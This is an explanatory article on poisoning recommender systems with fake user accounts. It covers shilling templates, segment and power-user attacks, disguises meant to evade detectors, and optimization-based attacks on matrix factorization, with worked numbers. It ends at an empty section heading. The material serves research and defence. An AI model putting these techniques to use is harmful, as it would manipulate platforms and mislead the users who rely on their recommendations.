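# Poisoning Recommender Systems and Online Learning Through Fake Users

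## How recommenders learn from users and what a fake user can change

Recommender systems are programs that choose which products, films, songs or posts to show each user. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the recorded behavior of other users. The method needs no description of the items. If people whose taste resembles Alice's enjoyed a book she has not read, the system recommends it to her.

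Anyone who controls several accounts can exploit this. An account's profile is its recorded ratings, clicks or purchases. Someone who wants to promote a book can open accounts, give each one a plausible history and use them all to rate the book highly. Researchers call this a shilling attack or profile-injection attack, and they call the book the target item. The fake profiles belong to sybil accounts, a term from network security for many accounts that one party controls and passes off as independent people. How far these accounts can shift recommendations depends on how the system turns profiles into predictions.

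### The rating matrix

A collaborative recommender starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item. Most of the cells are empty. The MovieLens 100K dataset, a standard test bed for early attack research, holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, so about 94 percent of its cells are blank. The recommender estimates the missing entries and uses the estimates to rank items for each user.

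The entries may be explicit ratings, such as one to five stars, or implicit signals, such as purchases and views. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a study of fake-user attacks, focuses on implicit signals because they are more common in real applications. Its matrix contains a 1 where a user has interacted with an item and a 0 where nothing is known, so a 0 may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) makes the same point about web logs. If visitors paid less attention to page A than to page B, they probably preferred B but did not necessarily dislike A.

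The kind of feedback a site records affects what an attacker can do. On a site with star ratings, a fake user can give a rival's product one star. On a site that records only clicks, a fake user can't enter negative feedback, so the attacker pushes an item down by raising others above it. In both cases the attacker adds rows to the matrix without changing the genuine ones.

### Nearest-neighbor prediction

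The oldest collaborative filtering algorithms compare rows directly. The user-based version predicts user $u$'s rating of item $i$ as

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v\in N} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v\in N}|w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is $u$'s average rating, $r_{v,i}$ is the rating that another user $v$ gave to item $i$, and $\bar r_v$ is $v$'s average. The neighborhood $N$ contains the $k$ users most similar to $u$ among those who have rated $i$. The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the two users, usually the Pearson correlation of their ratings:

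$$w_{u,v}=\frac{\sum_{j}(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j}(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

where $j$ runs over the items that both have rated. Subtracting the averages corrects for the fact that some people rate everything generously. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, set $k$ to 20, ignored neighbors with a correlation below 0.1, and reduced the weight of pairs with few items in common.

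A fake profile enters this formula as one more candidate $v$. To have any effect, it must correlate with $u$ well enough to join the neighborhood and rate the target above its own average. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues give a small example in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. Alice's closest match among seven genuine users has a correlation of 0.94 with her and gave a book 2 out of 5, so the system predicts a 2 for Alice. The book's author, Eve, then adds three fake profiles. One correlates perfectly with Alice's ratings and gives the book a 5, so the prediction becomes 5.

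In the example, the recommender copies the rating of a single nearest neighbor. With 20 neighbors, Eve needs enough fake profiles to outweigh the genuine ones. This is easiest for an obscure item, because only people who have rated the item can be neighbors. If a film has only seven genuine ratings, at least 13 of the 20 places are open to fakes.

The item-based version compares columns:

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j\in J}|s_{i,j}|}$$

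$J$ is the set of items most similar to $i$ among those that $u$ has rated, and $r_{u,j}$ is $u$'s own rating of item $j$. The similarity $s_{i,j}$ is commonly the adjusted cosine,

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{\sum_{v}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{v}(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{v}(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

with $v$ running over the users who rated both items. Alice's own ratings are now the raw material of her predictions, and Eve cannot touch them. She can only change the similarities. Each fake profile adds a term to the sums, and the term raises $s_{i,j}$ when the profile rates both items above its own average. Eve would therefore pair her book with one that Alice's circle already loves. A profile that gave five stars to everything would contribute nothing, because every deviation from its average would be zero.

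Lam and Riedl's experiments found that the item-based algorithm was much more resistant to attack than the user-based one. In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues explained in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that it is harder to manipulate because an attacker writes all the ratings in a fake user's profile but only some of the ratings for any item.

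### Matrix factorization and later models

Matrix factorization compresses the table. Each user $u$ gets a short vector of numbers $x_u$, each item $i$ gets a vector $y_i$ of the same length, and the predicted score is their product, $\hat r_{u,i}=x_u^\top y_i$. Training chooses the vectors that best reproduce the known ratings. With explicit ratings the usual loss is the squared error,

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}\left(r_{u,i}-x_u^\top y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_u\|x_u\|^2+\sum_i\|y_i\|^2\right)$$

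in which the term with $\lambda$ penalizes large vectors and so discourages the model from memorizing noise. With clicks the order of the items matters more than any exact value, and a common choice is a pairwise ranking loss:

$$-\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma\left(x_u^\top y_i-x_u^\top y_j\right)$$

The sum covers triples in which user $u$ interacted with item $i$ but not with item $j$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model scores $i$ further above $j$.

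A fake profile adds terms to these sums. If the user vectors are held fixed, the squared-error loss has an exact solution for the vector of item $i$:

$$y_i=\left(\sum_{u}x_u x_u^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\sum_{u}r_{u,i}\,x_u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and both sums run over everyone who rated the item, fake users included. Take the simplest case, with vectors of length one, every user's number equal to 1 and no penalty. The solution is then just the item's average rating. Ten fake five-star ratings lift an item with ten genuine ratings averaging 2 up to 3.5. They lift an item with a thousand such ratings to 2.03.

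With longer vectors, direction matters too. The other ratings in a fake profile determine where training places its user vector, and a high rating for the target pulls the target's vector toward that user vector. This raises the item's score for genuine users whose vectors point the same way. The pairwise loss has a similar effect, since each fake click on the target adds comparisons in which the target should score higher than another item.

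Neural recommenders replace the product of two vectors with a multilayer network, which can represent more complicated relations between a user and an item. Graph recommenders treat users and items as points, link each user to the items they interacted with, and compute each point's vector partly from its neighbors' vectors, over several rounds. A fake account that clicks on a popular item and on the target creates a path of three links from every genuine user of the popular item to the target. Some models also use side features, such as a user's age or the text of a review, so a convincing fake account must supply those too. Fake data affect all these models through ordinary training, because the platform fits each model's parameters to a dataset that includes the fake data.

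### What a fake profile contains

In a promotional profile, the attacker normally gives the target item the highest possible rating and adds filler items to make the profile resemble a genuine user's. Williams and colleagues describe filler items as a group that the attacker picks at random and rates according to some rule. Some attacks add selected items, picked for a purpose, such as best-sellers that many people have rated or fantasy novels that the intended readers love. The rest of the catalog stays unrated. An attack's strength varies with filler size, which is the share of the catalog that the profile rates.

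Researchers call an attack a push if it promotes its target and a nuke if it demotes it. Other attackers want to make recommendations worse for everybody. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, associate this general damage with competitors of the platform and item-level manipulation with individual vendors. An attacker can also combine aims, as in Burke and colleagues' example of a seller who wants her product to rise while its rivals in the same genre fall. They propose scoring such an attack by the change in the attacker's expected utility, which is the sum of the values the attacker assigns to the possible recommendation outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) adds a further aim, making the recommendations unfair.

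Attackers also differ in what they know. The perfect-knowledge attack in the early literature reproduces the exact distribution of genuine profiles and changes only the target item's rating. Burke and colleagues doubted that this was feasible in practice. An attacker with less information may know each item's average rating, which many sites display, or only the average across the whole site. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even with little such knowledge.

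Work on trained models borrows its terms from computer security. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and training data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and may train a surrogate model, a substitute recommender used to prepare the attack. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Researchers apply these labels loosely. For example, *IndirectAD* (2025) calls its attack black-box because the attacker does not know the model, yet it assumes access to part of the training data, arguing that companies such as Amazon and Steam have made some of their data public. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) instead states the share of the training data that the attacker can see, which makes results easier to compare. It assumes the attacker does not know the model because real platforms may combine several models and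 update them often. *Spattack* (2025), which studies recommenders trained across users' own devices, criticizes earlier attacks for requiring all or much of the interaction history, since real data are often scattered or private.

### Measuring an attack

Attack size is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of the number of genuine ones. In a system with 1,000 genuine users, ten fake profiles are a 1 percent attack. Some papers, including *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation*, use the term for the raw count, so two reported sizes may not be comparable. Adding fake profiles does not always strengthen an attack. In an experiment on data from the music site Last.fm, the method in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* was most effective with 20 fake profiles, neither the smallest nor the largest number tested, and with 300 interactions per profile, close to the average for a genuine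 user. Attack size also doesn't measure how hard it is to open accounts and keep them open. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that its low-budget tests do not cover a platform's full defenses against abuse.

Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted rating. For a set $U$ of genuine users and target $i$,

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat r'_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i}\right)$$

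where the prime marks the prediction after the attack. Hit ratio at $K$ is the share of genuine users whose top $K$ recommendations include the target.

Suppose an attack raises four users' predictions for the target from 2, 3, 3 and 4 to 3, 4, 4 and 5. The prediction shift is 1.0. If the target then enters only the fourth user's top ten, the hit ratio at 10 is 25 percent.

The two measures can disagree. Lam and Riedl pointed out that raising a prediction from 2 to 3 matters far less than raising it from 4 to 5, because an item with a predicted rating of 3 rarely makes the list. They chose a cutoff of 40 for their own list-based measure after finding that the median search for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. A nuke attack likewise succeeds if the target drops off the list, even if its predicted rating is still far above the minimum. A hit ratio has to be compared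 with its value before the attack, since a popular item may already appear on many lists.

### When the fake data take effect

Most published attacks assume batch retraining, in which the platform stores interactions and periodically refits its model. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025), for example, the attacker injects the fake users before the platform retrains. The profiles don't affect the model until it is retrained, so the operator has until then to find and delete them.

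Online learning updates the model as each interaction arrives, typically with a small correction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z_t)$$

The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters at step $t$, $z_t$ for the new interaction, $\ell$ for the loss on it and $\eta$ for the step size. A fake click can now alter the model immediately. An attacker who can see the recommendations can observe how they change and use that to choose the next click. Deleting the account later removes its records, but the changes its clicks made to the parameters remain unless the operator restores an earlier version of the model or retrains it. Nearest-neighbor systems have no trained parameters of this kind, and a new profile takes effect as soon as the system recomputes its similarities.

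### Origins of the research

Early researchers compared collaborative filtering algorithms mainly by how accurately they predicted honest ratings. In 2002, Michael O'Mahony and colleagues argued in *Towards Robust Collaborative Filtering* that this comparison omitted robustness, the ability to predict well from erroneous data, and that designers should consider errors that malicious users introduce on purpose. A longer analysis by O'Mahony and colleagues, published in 2004, divided robustness into accuracy, the overall quality of recommendations, and stability, how far an attack moves the predictions for the targeted item. The distinction matters because an attack can move one product up users' recommendation lists while barely changing the system's average error.

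Lam and Riedl, whose research group at the University of Minnesota ran MovieLens, took up the question the same year. They could point to commercial precedents. Sony Pictures had admitted in June 2001 to promoting films with quotes from critics who did not exist, and some eBay users were buying good feedback from other members. They also saw that an attack could reinforce itself. An earlier experiment had shown that people tend to rate a film closer to the prediction they see, so genuine users who see a manipulated prediction may add ratings that support it.

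Their paper describes an attack along six dimensions: its intent, the users and items it targets, the knowledge it requires, its cost, its dependence on a particular algorithm, and its detectability. Cost includes the number of accounts and ratings, the effort of gathering information, and obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. They expected an arms race over detection like the one over spam email. In their own experiments, they did not try to limit the attacks' cost or hide them. They reasoned that operators who could not notice even brute-force attacks had cause for concern.

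## Fake profiles built from fixed templates

The earliest attacks build every fake profile from one template. The template specifies which items to rate besides the target and how to choose their ratings, and the attacker can follow it without access to the recommender's internals. Templates differ in how much the attacker must learn beforehand and in how many profiles and ratings the attacker must enter. Mobasher and colleagues point out that the number of profiles and ratings matters even to an attacker with automated accounts, because a site can limit how quickly new profiles grow.

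### Random and average profiles

To promote a target, a random profile gives it the highest rating and draws every other rating from a bell curve centered on the site's overall average. Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the values for MovieLens, and noted that an outsider could estimate them from a sample of users' ratings. An average profile instead centers each film's rating on that film's average. The attacker therefore needs an average for every film, which MovieLens showed its users and the Internet Movie Database published for anyone. To demote a target, the attacker gives it the lowest rating and generates the other ratings the same way.

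Both templates work well against user-based systems. Most people rate acclaimed films above their own average and bad films below it. An average profile has the same pattern, so it correlates with many users at once. A random profile correlates with a user only by chance, but this happens often enough to matter when the system accepts neighbors with a low correlation. Lam and Riedl set the minimum at 0.1, and about one random profile in six would exceed that by chance if the profile and the user had both rated the same 100 films.

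### A worked example

Three genuine users have rated all five films, and a fourth, Ana, has rated all but the target, which she has not seen. The attacker adds one average profile, which gives the target a 5 and each of the other films its average rating.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
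| Dev | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fake | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Ana's average is 3, so her ratings deviate from it by 2, 1, −1 and −2. Ben's average is 2.8, and his ratings of the same four films deviate by 2.2, 1.2, −1.8 and −0.8. Their correlation is

$$w_{\text{Ana,Ben}}=\frac{2(2.2)+1(1.2)+(-1)(-1.8)+(-2)(-0.8)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10.16}}=\frac{9.0}{10.08}=0.89$$

Cara's correlation with Ana is also 0.89. Dev's is −0.89, and the system ignores negative correlations. Ben and Cara each rated the target 0.8 below their own average, so before the attack the prediction for Ana is

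$$3+\frac{0.89(-0.8)+0.89(-0.8)}{0.89+0.89}=2.2$$

The fake profile averages 3.4. Its four filler ratings deviate by 0.6, 0.6, −1.4 and −1.4, which gives a correlation with Ana of $6.0/6.81=0.88$. Its rating of the target is 1.6 above its average. The new prediction is

$$3+\frac{0.89(-0.8)+0.89(-0.8)+0.88(1.6)}{0.89+0.89+0.88}=2.99$$

One account has raised the prediction by 0.79 points, although its similarity to Ana is slightly lower than Ben's or Cara's. It has more effect because its rating of the target is twice as far from its average as their ratings are from theirs. A second copy would raise the prediction to 3.39. However many copies the attacker adds, the prediction can't exceed 4.6, which is Ana's average plus the 1.6 points by which the fake profile's rating of the target exceeds its own average.

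### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Lam and Riedl tested both templates on a much larger dataset of 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles and either pushed or nuked a set of 22 target films, which ranged from an unreleased film with no ratings to one with 2,654. They ran each combination against a user-based and an item-based algorithm, for a total of 24 experiments. The table below gives the results for 100 fake profiles, an attack size of 1.3 percent. Top-40 appearances are the average number of target films in a user's first 40 recommendations.

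| Attack | Prediction, user-based | Top-40 appearances, user-based | Prediction, item-based | Top-40 appearances, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random push | +0.83 | +1,649% | +0.07 | +229% |
| Average push | +1.30 | +1,918% | +0.47 | +117% |
| Random nuke | −0.76 | −32% | +0.09 | +333% |
| Average nuke | −0.96 | −75% | −0.36 | −71% |

These percentages are increases over low baselines. Before the attack, the average user's top 40 contained 0.57 of the 22 targets on the user-based system and 0.24 on the item-based one. The 1,918 percent rise on the user-based system therefore put about 11 or 12 targets on the average list, while the 117 percent rise on the item-based system brought the average to about half a target. Lam and Riedl doubted that the item-based gains would be worth an attacker's effort.

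On the item-based algorithm, random profiles meant to demote the target items made the system recommend those items more than four times as often. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, though they had seen small examples in which pushing an item for some users lowered it for others. In a push on the same algorithm, 25 average profiles raised top-40 appearances by 158 percent, a larger increase than 100 such profiles did.

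The operator would have had trouble noticing any of this from the system's accuracy. Mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, never rose by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale. But some of the increases were as large as the differences that researchers call significant when they compare algorithms, so Lam and Riedl left open whether routine accuracy checks can detect attacks.

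Each fake profile rated every film, so anyone looking at individual accounts would have spotted the attack at once. The profiles were this long because the algorithm scaled down the correlation between any two users with fewer than 50 films in common, which would have left a short fake profile with little influence. Rating every film also makes the attack far bigger than 1.3 percent suggests, since a hundred profiles with 3,404 ratings each add 340,400 ratings to a dataset of just under a million.

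Mobasher and colleagues found that, on a user-based system, average profiles that rate only a small subset of the catalog can work as well as those that rate all of it. The attacker then has fewer averages to look up. Random profiles usually do need to rate the whole catalog, according to Williams and colleagues.

On the user-based system, films with few ratings were the easiest to push. A film's number of ratings accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how much the average attack raised its recommendations. New releases start out with few ratings, and their makers have the most to gain from promoting them. Lam and Riedl also raised the number of neighbors from 20 to 500 to make it harder for fakes to crowd out genuine users, but the system became slightly easier to attack.

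### Bandwagon, love/hate and reverse bandwagon profiles

Other templates spare the attacker the work of looking up film averages. A bandwagon profile gives the highest rating to the target and a handful of best-sellers, then fills the rest as a random profile does. A few products in any market attract most of the ratings, so nearly every user has rated some of them and shares items with the fake profile. The attacker only needs to know which products are popular, and that information is public. Williams and colleagues describe the bandwagon attack as nearly as effective as the average attack on user-based systems. Burke and colleagues caution that one or two best-sellers would not be enough in practice, because deployed recommenders compare two users only if they have rated a minimum number of the same items.

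The love/hate template requires no knowledge. In its nuke form, the attacker picks fillers at random, gives them all the highest rating and gives the target the lowest. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) also defines a push form with the two ratings swapped. The nuke form can hurt a target on a user-based system because the prediction formula uses the difference between a profile's rating of the target and its average rating. A profile that gives twenty fillers a 5 and the target a 1 averages 4.81, so its rating of the target is 3.81 points below its average. If the fillers averaged 3.6, as in a random profile, the gap would be only 2.48. The drawback is that the profile correlates positively only with users who, on balance, rated the shared fillers above their own average.

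Reverse bandwagon profiles use unpopular items where bandwagon profiles use best-sellers. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* defines the push form as giving these items the lowest rating and the target the highest, and swaps the ratings for a nuke. The attacker has to know which items are unpopular. To demote a target on an item-based system, an attacker could also give the lowest rating to both the target and the unpopular items. Two below-average ratings raise the similarity of two items just as two above-average ratings do, so the system would predict the target's rating from items that people dislike.

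### Why item-based systems resist, and the segment attack

Random, average and bandwagon profiles all do poorly against item-based systems, where a fake profile can change only the similarities between items. For each filler film, the profile adds a term to the sum used to compute that film's similarity to the target. The term is the product of the two films' rating deviations from the profile's mean. In a random push profile, the target's deviation is always positive, but a filler film's is as likely to be negative as positive, so over many profiles the terms mostly cancel. Average profiles do slightly better because they consistently rate well-liked films above the profile's mean, which makes the target slightly more similar to those films. This fits Lam and Riedl's measurements, in which average profiles shifted predictions by 0.47 points and random profiles by 0.07.

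Burke and colleagues concluded that an attack on an item-based system must deliberately vary its ratings. Their consistency attack, which they later called the favorite-item attack, rates the target the same as films that one particular user likes and differently from films that user doesn't like. In an example with seven genuine users and five fake profiles, the similarity between the target and the user's favorite item rose from −0.78 to 0.77. But the attacker has to know that user's tastes and needs new profiles for each additional user, so the attack is mainly useful as an upper bound on what is possible.

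Mobasher and colleagues made the idea practical by aiming at a group with predictable tastes. A segment profile gives the highest rating to the target and a few items the group loves, and the lowest rating to all its fillers. A novelist promoting her own children's fantasy book could use the Harry Potter books as the items the group loves. She would need a rough idea of what fantasy readers like, but no ratings data.

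In the five-film example, Ana loves films 1 and 2. An average profile adds $0.6\times1.6=0.96$ to the sum that links either film to the target. A segment profile that rates both films and the target 5, and the other two films 1, adds $1.6\times1.6=2.56$. Before any attack, the links from films 1 and 2 to the target are negative, and the item-based prediction for Ana is 1.53, based on the two films she dislikes. Two average profiles leave both links negative. Two segment profiles make them positive and turn the links to the disliked films negative, which raises Ana's prediction to 4.49.

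Mobasher and colleagues used MovieLens 100K and defined a segment of users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack promoted 50 target films, a cross-section of the catalog, to these users. With an attack size of 1 percent, about ten profiles, the item-based predictions for users in the segment rose by 0.6 points, the figure that Williams and colleagues gave the following year. The effect was unremarkable when averaged over all users, but within the segment it exceeded that of the average attack, which requires far more knowledge. The result also held for a second segment, defined by Harrison Ford's films.

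Mobasher and colleagues compared users who had liked at least one, two or three of the horror films. The attack's effect grew with each additional film, though it was already strong for those who had liked two.

Williams and colleagues found that segment profiles also work well against user-based systems, but these profiles can't easily push down competing items at the same time. Burke and colleagues pointed out that the simple approach fails on a user-based system because a profile that gives low ratings to popular fantasy novels no longer resembles the fantasy readers it is meant to reach.

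Recommenders that use trained models are also vulnerable. Shams and Leith (2023) studied matrix factorization, where users fall into a few clusters by taste, and found that an attacker can promote an item to a chosen cluster with little effort. Some items were more susceptible than others.

### Probe and power-user profiles

An attacker can also make a fake profile convincing by taking its ratings from the system itself. To build a probe profile, a template that O'Mahony and colleagues studied, the attacker rates a few seed items, asks for recommendations and uses the predicted ratings as filler. A user-based system computes those predictions from the neighbors of the seed profile, so the finished profile agrees with a real group of users. The attacker needs little more than the seed items to start but must spend time querying the system. Burke and colleagues use "probing attack" differently,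 for a series of small trial attacks meant to reveal which algorithm a site runs.

Power-user profiles imitate the users who most influence other people's recommendations. Seminario (2015), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Robustness Impacts of Power User Attacks*, identified these users in three ways: by how many other users' neighborhoods they belong to, by their total similarity to other users, and by how many items they have rated. The attacker generates synthetic profiles with the same statistical characteristics. Seminario tested the attack on film ratings from MovieLens and music ratings from Yahoo, against user-based and item-based algorithms and a form of matrix factorization.

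Power users making up 5 percent or less of the user base had significant effects on both predictions and top lists. Selecting them by neighborhood membership found the most influential users for user-based film recommendations, but an attacker needs a great deal of data to do this. Selecting them by number of ratings took almost no effort and also produced effective profiles, so Seminario judged it the most efficient method. Selecting them by total similarity worked less well than either. Item-based systems were also vulnerable to a variant that builds profiles around influential items and promotes several targets at once. A 5 percent attack is still large, five times the size of the horror-film experiment, and Seminario noted that the results needed checking on datasets with millions of users.

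### Disguises

Every template leaves regularities in the data. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of attacks and defenses, classifies template-based attacks as "heuristic" and notes that they are easier to detect because they rely on a single generation strategy. Attackers can respond by changing the template just enough to hide the regularities.

One such pattern is the choice of filler items. Genuine users rate popular films far more often than obscure ones, so a profile whose fillers come evenly from the whole catalog stands out. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang proposed the average-over-popular attack in 2009 to avoid this. As Seminario describes it, the attacker draws fillers only from the most popular few percent of items, and chooses the exact percentage so that the detector proposed in the same study can't pick out the profiles. Against a user-based system, this need not make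 the attack much less effective, since a fake profile is most likely to share popular films with genuine users.

Other disguises alter the ratings. The attacker can add random noise to them, or give the target a 4 instead of a 5. In the worked example, lowering the fake profile's rating of the target to 4 raises the profile's correlation with Ana from 0.88 to 0.93, but the target's predicted rating reaches only 2.75 instead of 2.99. This reduces the effect of the attack by about 30 percent, and the attacker would need more accounts to make up for it.

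Those accounts can also divide the targets among themselves. Su, Zeng and Chen (2005), in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, described organized groups whose members rate plenty of unrelated items normally and add a few dishonest ratings. Either every member rates every target, which is the simpler arrangement, or each member rates only some of them. They reported that companies and "click-clubs" were already selling the second service, sending each employee or member a different part of the target list. No two accounts then need to have the same set of targets, which makes the group harder to spot. However, if each member covers half the targets, the group has to be twice as large to give every target the same number of ratings.

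Su and colleagues simulated both arrangements on film ratings from the EachMovie dataset, with 200 users for training and 1,800 for testing. Each fake user gave random ratings to 100 films and then rated either all ten of the group's targets or five of them. The recommender's mean absolute error under attack was almost the same, at 1.088 with all ten targets and 1.085 with five. They did not report how much the targets' predicted ratings changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much less effectively a group promotes its targets when it divides them. Researchers are still developing the idea, most recently with AI agents in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026).

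## Fake profiles computed by optimization

An attacker who knows a site's algorithm and has its training data can compute which fake profiles will change its recommendations most, instead of building the same profiles from a template whatever the algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this for matrix factorization, assuming an attacker with full knowledge in order to find out how bad an attack could get. Later researchers applied the idea to graph-based and neural recommenders, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) applied it to nearest-neighbor prediction.

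### The two-level problem

The attacker chooses the fake data, and the platform then trains on genuine and fake data together:

$$\max_{\tilde R}\;G(\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[L(\theta;R)+L(\theta;\tilde R)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the genuine ratings, $\tilde R$ the fake ones, $L$ the training loss, and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. $G$ measures how well the result serves the attacker. The attacker must also keep to the site's rating scale and to limits on the number of fake profiles and the ratings in each. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimization is nested inside another.

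For a push attack, Li and colleagues defined $G$ as the sum of the target's predicted ratings. For general damage, they used the squared change in all predictions for items that users had not rated. An attacker can also combine the two and give damage a negative weight. The attack then raises the target's predicted ratings while disturbing other recommendations as little as possible, so the operator has fewer changes to notice.

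The problem is hard partly because the entries are discrete. With 100 fake accounts and 300 items to click or not click, there are $2^{30{,}000}$ possible attacks. The hit ratio is also hard to optimize because it stays flat until the target enters a user's recommendation list, then jumps. And the attacker has to retrain the recommender to score each candidate attack.

Most attacks deal with the discreteness in the same way. They let ratings take any value on the scale during the search and convert them to whole numbers at the end. They also replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss, such as

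$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i\in\text{top }K\text{ of }u}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,t})/b}}$$

which falls as the predicted rating of the target $t$ approaches and passes those of the items on each user's list. The constant $b$ sets how sharply it falls. The attacker can then improve the fake ratings in small steps along the gradient. That still requires knowing how the trained model would respond to a small change in one fake rating.

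### The gradient for matrix factorization

By the chain rule, the effect of a fake rating on the goal is its effect on the trained parameters multiplied by their effect on the goal. The second factor is simple to compute. The first is difficult because the parameters come out of a training procedure, so there is no formula to differentiate. Li and colleagues used the fact that the derivative of the training loss is zero at its minimum. Suppose one fake user has the vector $\tilde x$ and gives item $i$ the rating $\tilde r_i$. Setting the derivative with respect to the item's vector $y_i$ to zero gives the exact solution from the opening section, here with the fake user's terms written separately:

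$$A_i\,y_i=\sum_u r_{u,i}\,x_u+\tilde r_i\,\tilde x,\qquad A_i=\lambda I+\sum_u x_ux_u^\top+\tilde x\tilde x^\top$$

The sums run over the genuine users who rated the item. Now hold all the user vectors fixed and raise $\tilde r_i$ slightly. Only the last term on the right changes, so

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\tilde r_i}=A_i^{-1}\tilde x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\hat r_{u,i}}{\partial\tilde r_i}=x_u^\top A_i^{-1}\tilde x$$

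Suppose each vector has a single entry and the penalty is $\lambda=1$. Two genuine users, each with the number 1, have rated the target 2. Carl, whose number is 2, has not rated it. Without an attack, the target's number is $4/3$ and Carl's predicted rating is 2.67. A fake user with the number 2 then rates the target 5. This makes $A=1+1+1+4=7$, the target's number $(2+2+10)/7=2$, and Carl's predicted rating 4. Each additional point in the fake rating raises Carl's prediction by $2\times2/7=0.57$. If 20 such genuine users had rated the target instead of two, each additional point would raise it by only 0.16.

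The calculation treats the fake user's number as fixed, but training derives it from the whole profile. Suppose the profile contains one filler, whose number is 2 and which the fake user rates 4. The fake user's number is then $(5\times2+4\times2)/(1+4+4)=2$, as assumed. If the attacker lowers the filler's rating to 3, and training refits the fake user's number and the target's until both settle, the fake user's number falls to 1.75 and the target's rises to 2.10, which raises Carl's prediction to 4.20. The target's number rises because the fake user's number is smaller, so the target's must be larger for the predicted rating to come close to 5. The derivative above omits this effect because it assumes that a filler's rating affects only that filler.

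Li and colleagues tested their attack on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings. It damaged predictions more, and moved a chosen film's ratings further, than profiles with random films and random ratings. However, it chose each fake user's films at random, and a simple statistical test could separate the fake users from genuine ones. A second version pulled each rating toward the film's genuine average and added random noise at every optimization step. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer detected the fake users.

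### Influence functions

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, kept this gradient but aimed it at top-ten lists, using the smooth loss above. They also restricted the sum to the genuine users who matter most to the target's predictions. To find them, they used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one rating disappeared from the training data, without retraining. If $n$ is the number of ratings, removing user $k$'s rating of item $j$ changes user $o$'s prediction for the target by about

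$$\frac1n\,\nabla\hat r_{o,t}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{k,j}$$

The last factor is the pull of that one rating on the parameters. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, turns this pull into a shift in the parameters, and the first factor turns the shift into a change in the prediction. A user's influence is the sum of the sizes of these changes over all of that user's ratings and everyone's predictions. The attack optimizes for the 400 most influential users.

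On Yelp data with 11,534 users, the hit ratio at 10 for a random target was 0.15 percent before the attack. An attack size of 0.5 percent, or 58 fake accounts, raised it to 22.6 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for the better of Li and colleagues' two methods. Optimizing for all users did about as well, at 23.0 percent, but optimizing for 400 random users reached only 16.5 percent. The main benefit of the influence calculation on Yelp was therefore that the attacker did not have to optimize for all users. On Amazon music ratings, it also made the attack stronger, with a hit ratio of 15.2 percent compared with 13.6 percent when optimizing for all users. At an attack size of 5 percent, the choice of method hardly mattered on Yelp, since all of them reached between 64 and 68 percent.

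These figures are high partly because the average Yelp item had only 20 ratings, so 58 fake five-star ratings would outnumber the genuine ones almost three to one. The optimization determines only which 20 filler items each profile rates. Fang and colleagues then discard the computed ratings and draw new ones around each item's average, as in an average profile, to make the accounts harder to detect.

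### Differentiating through training

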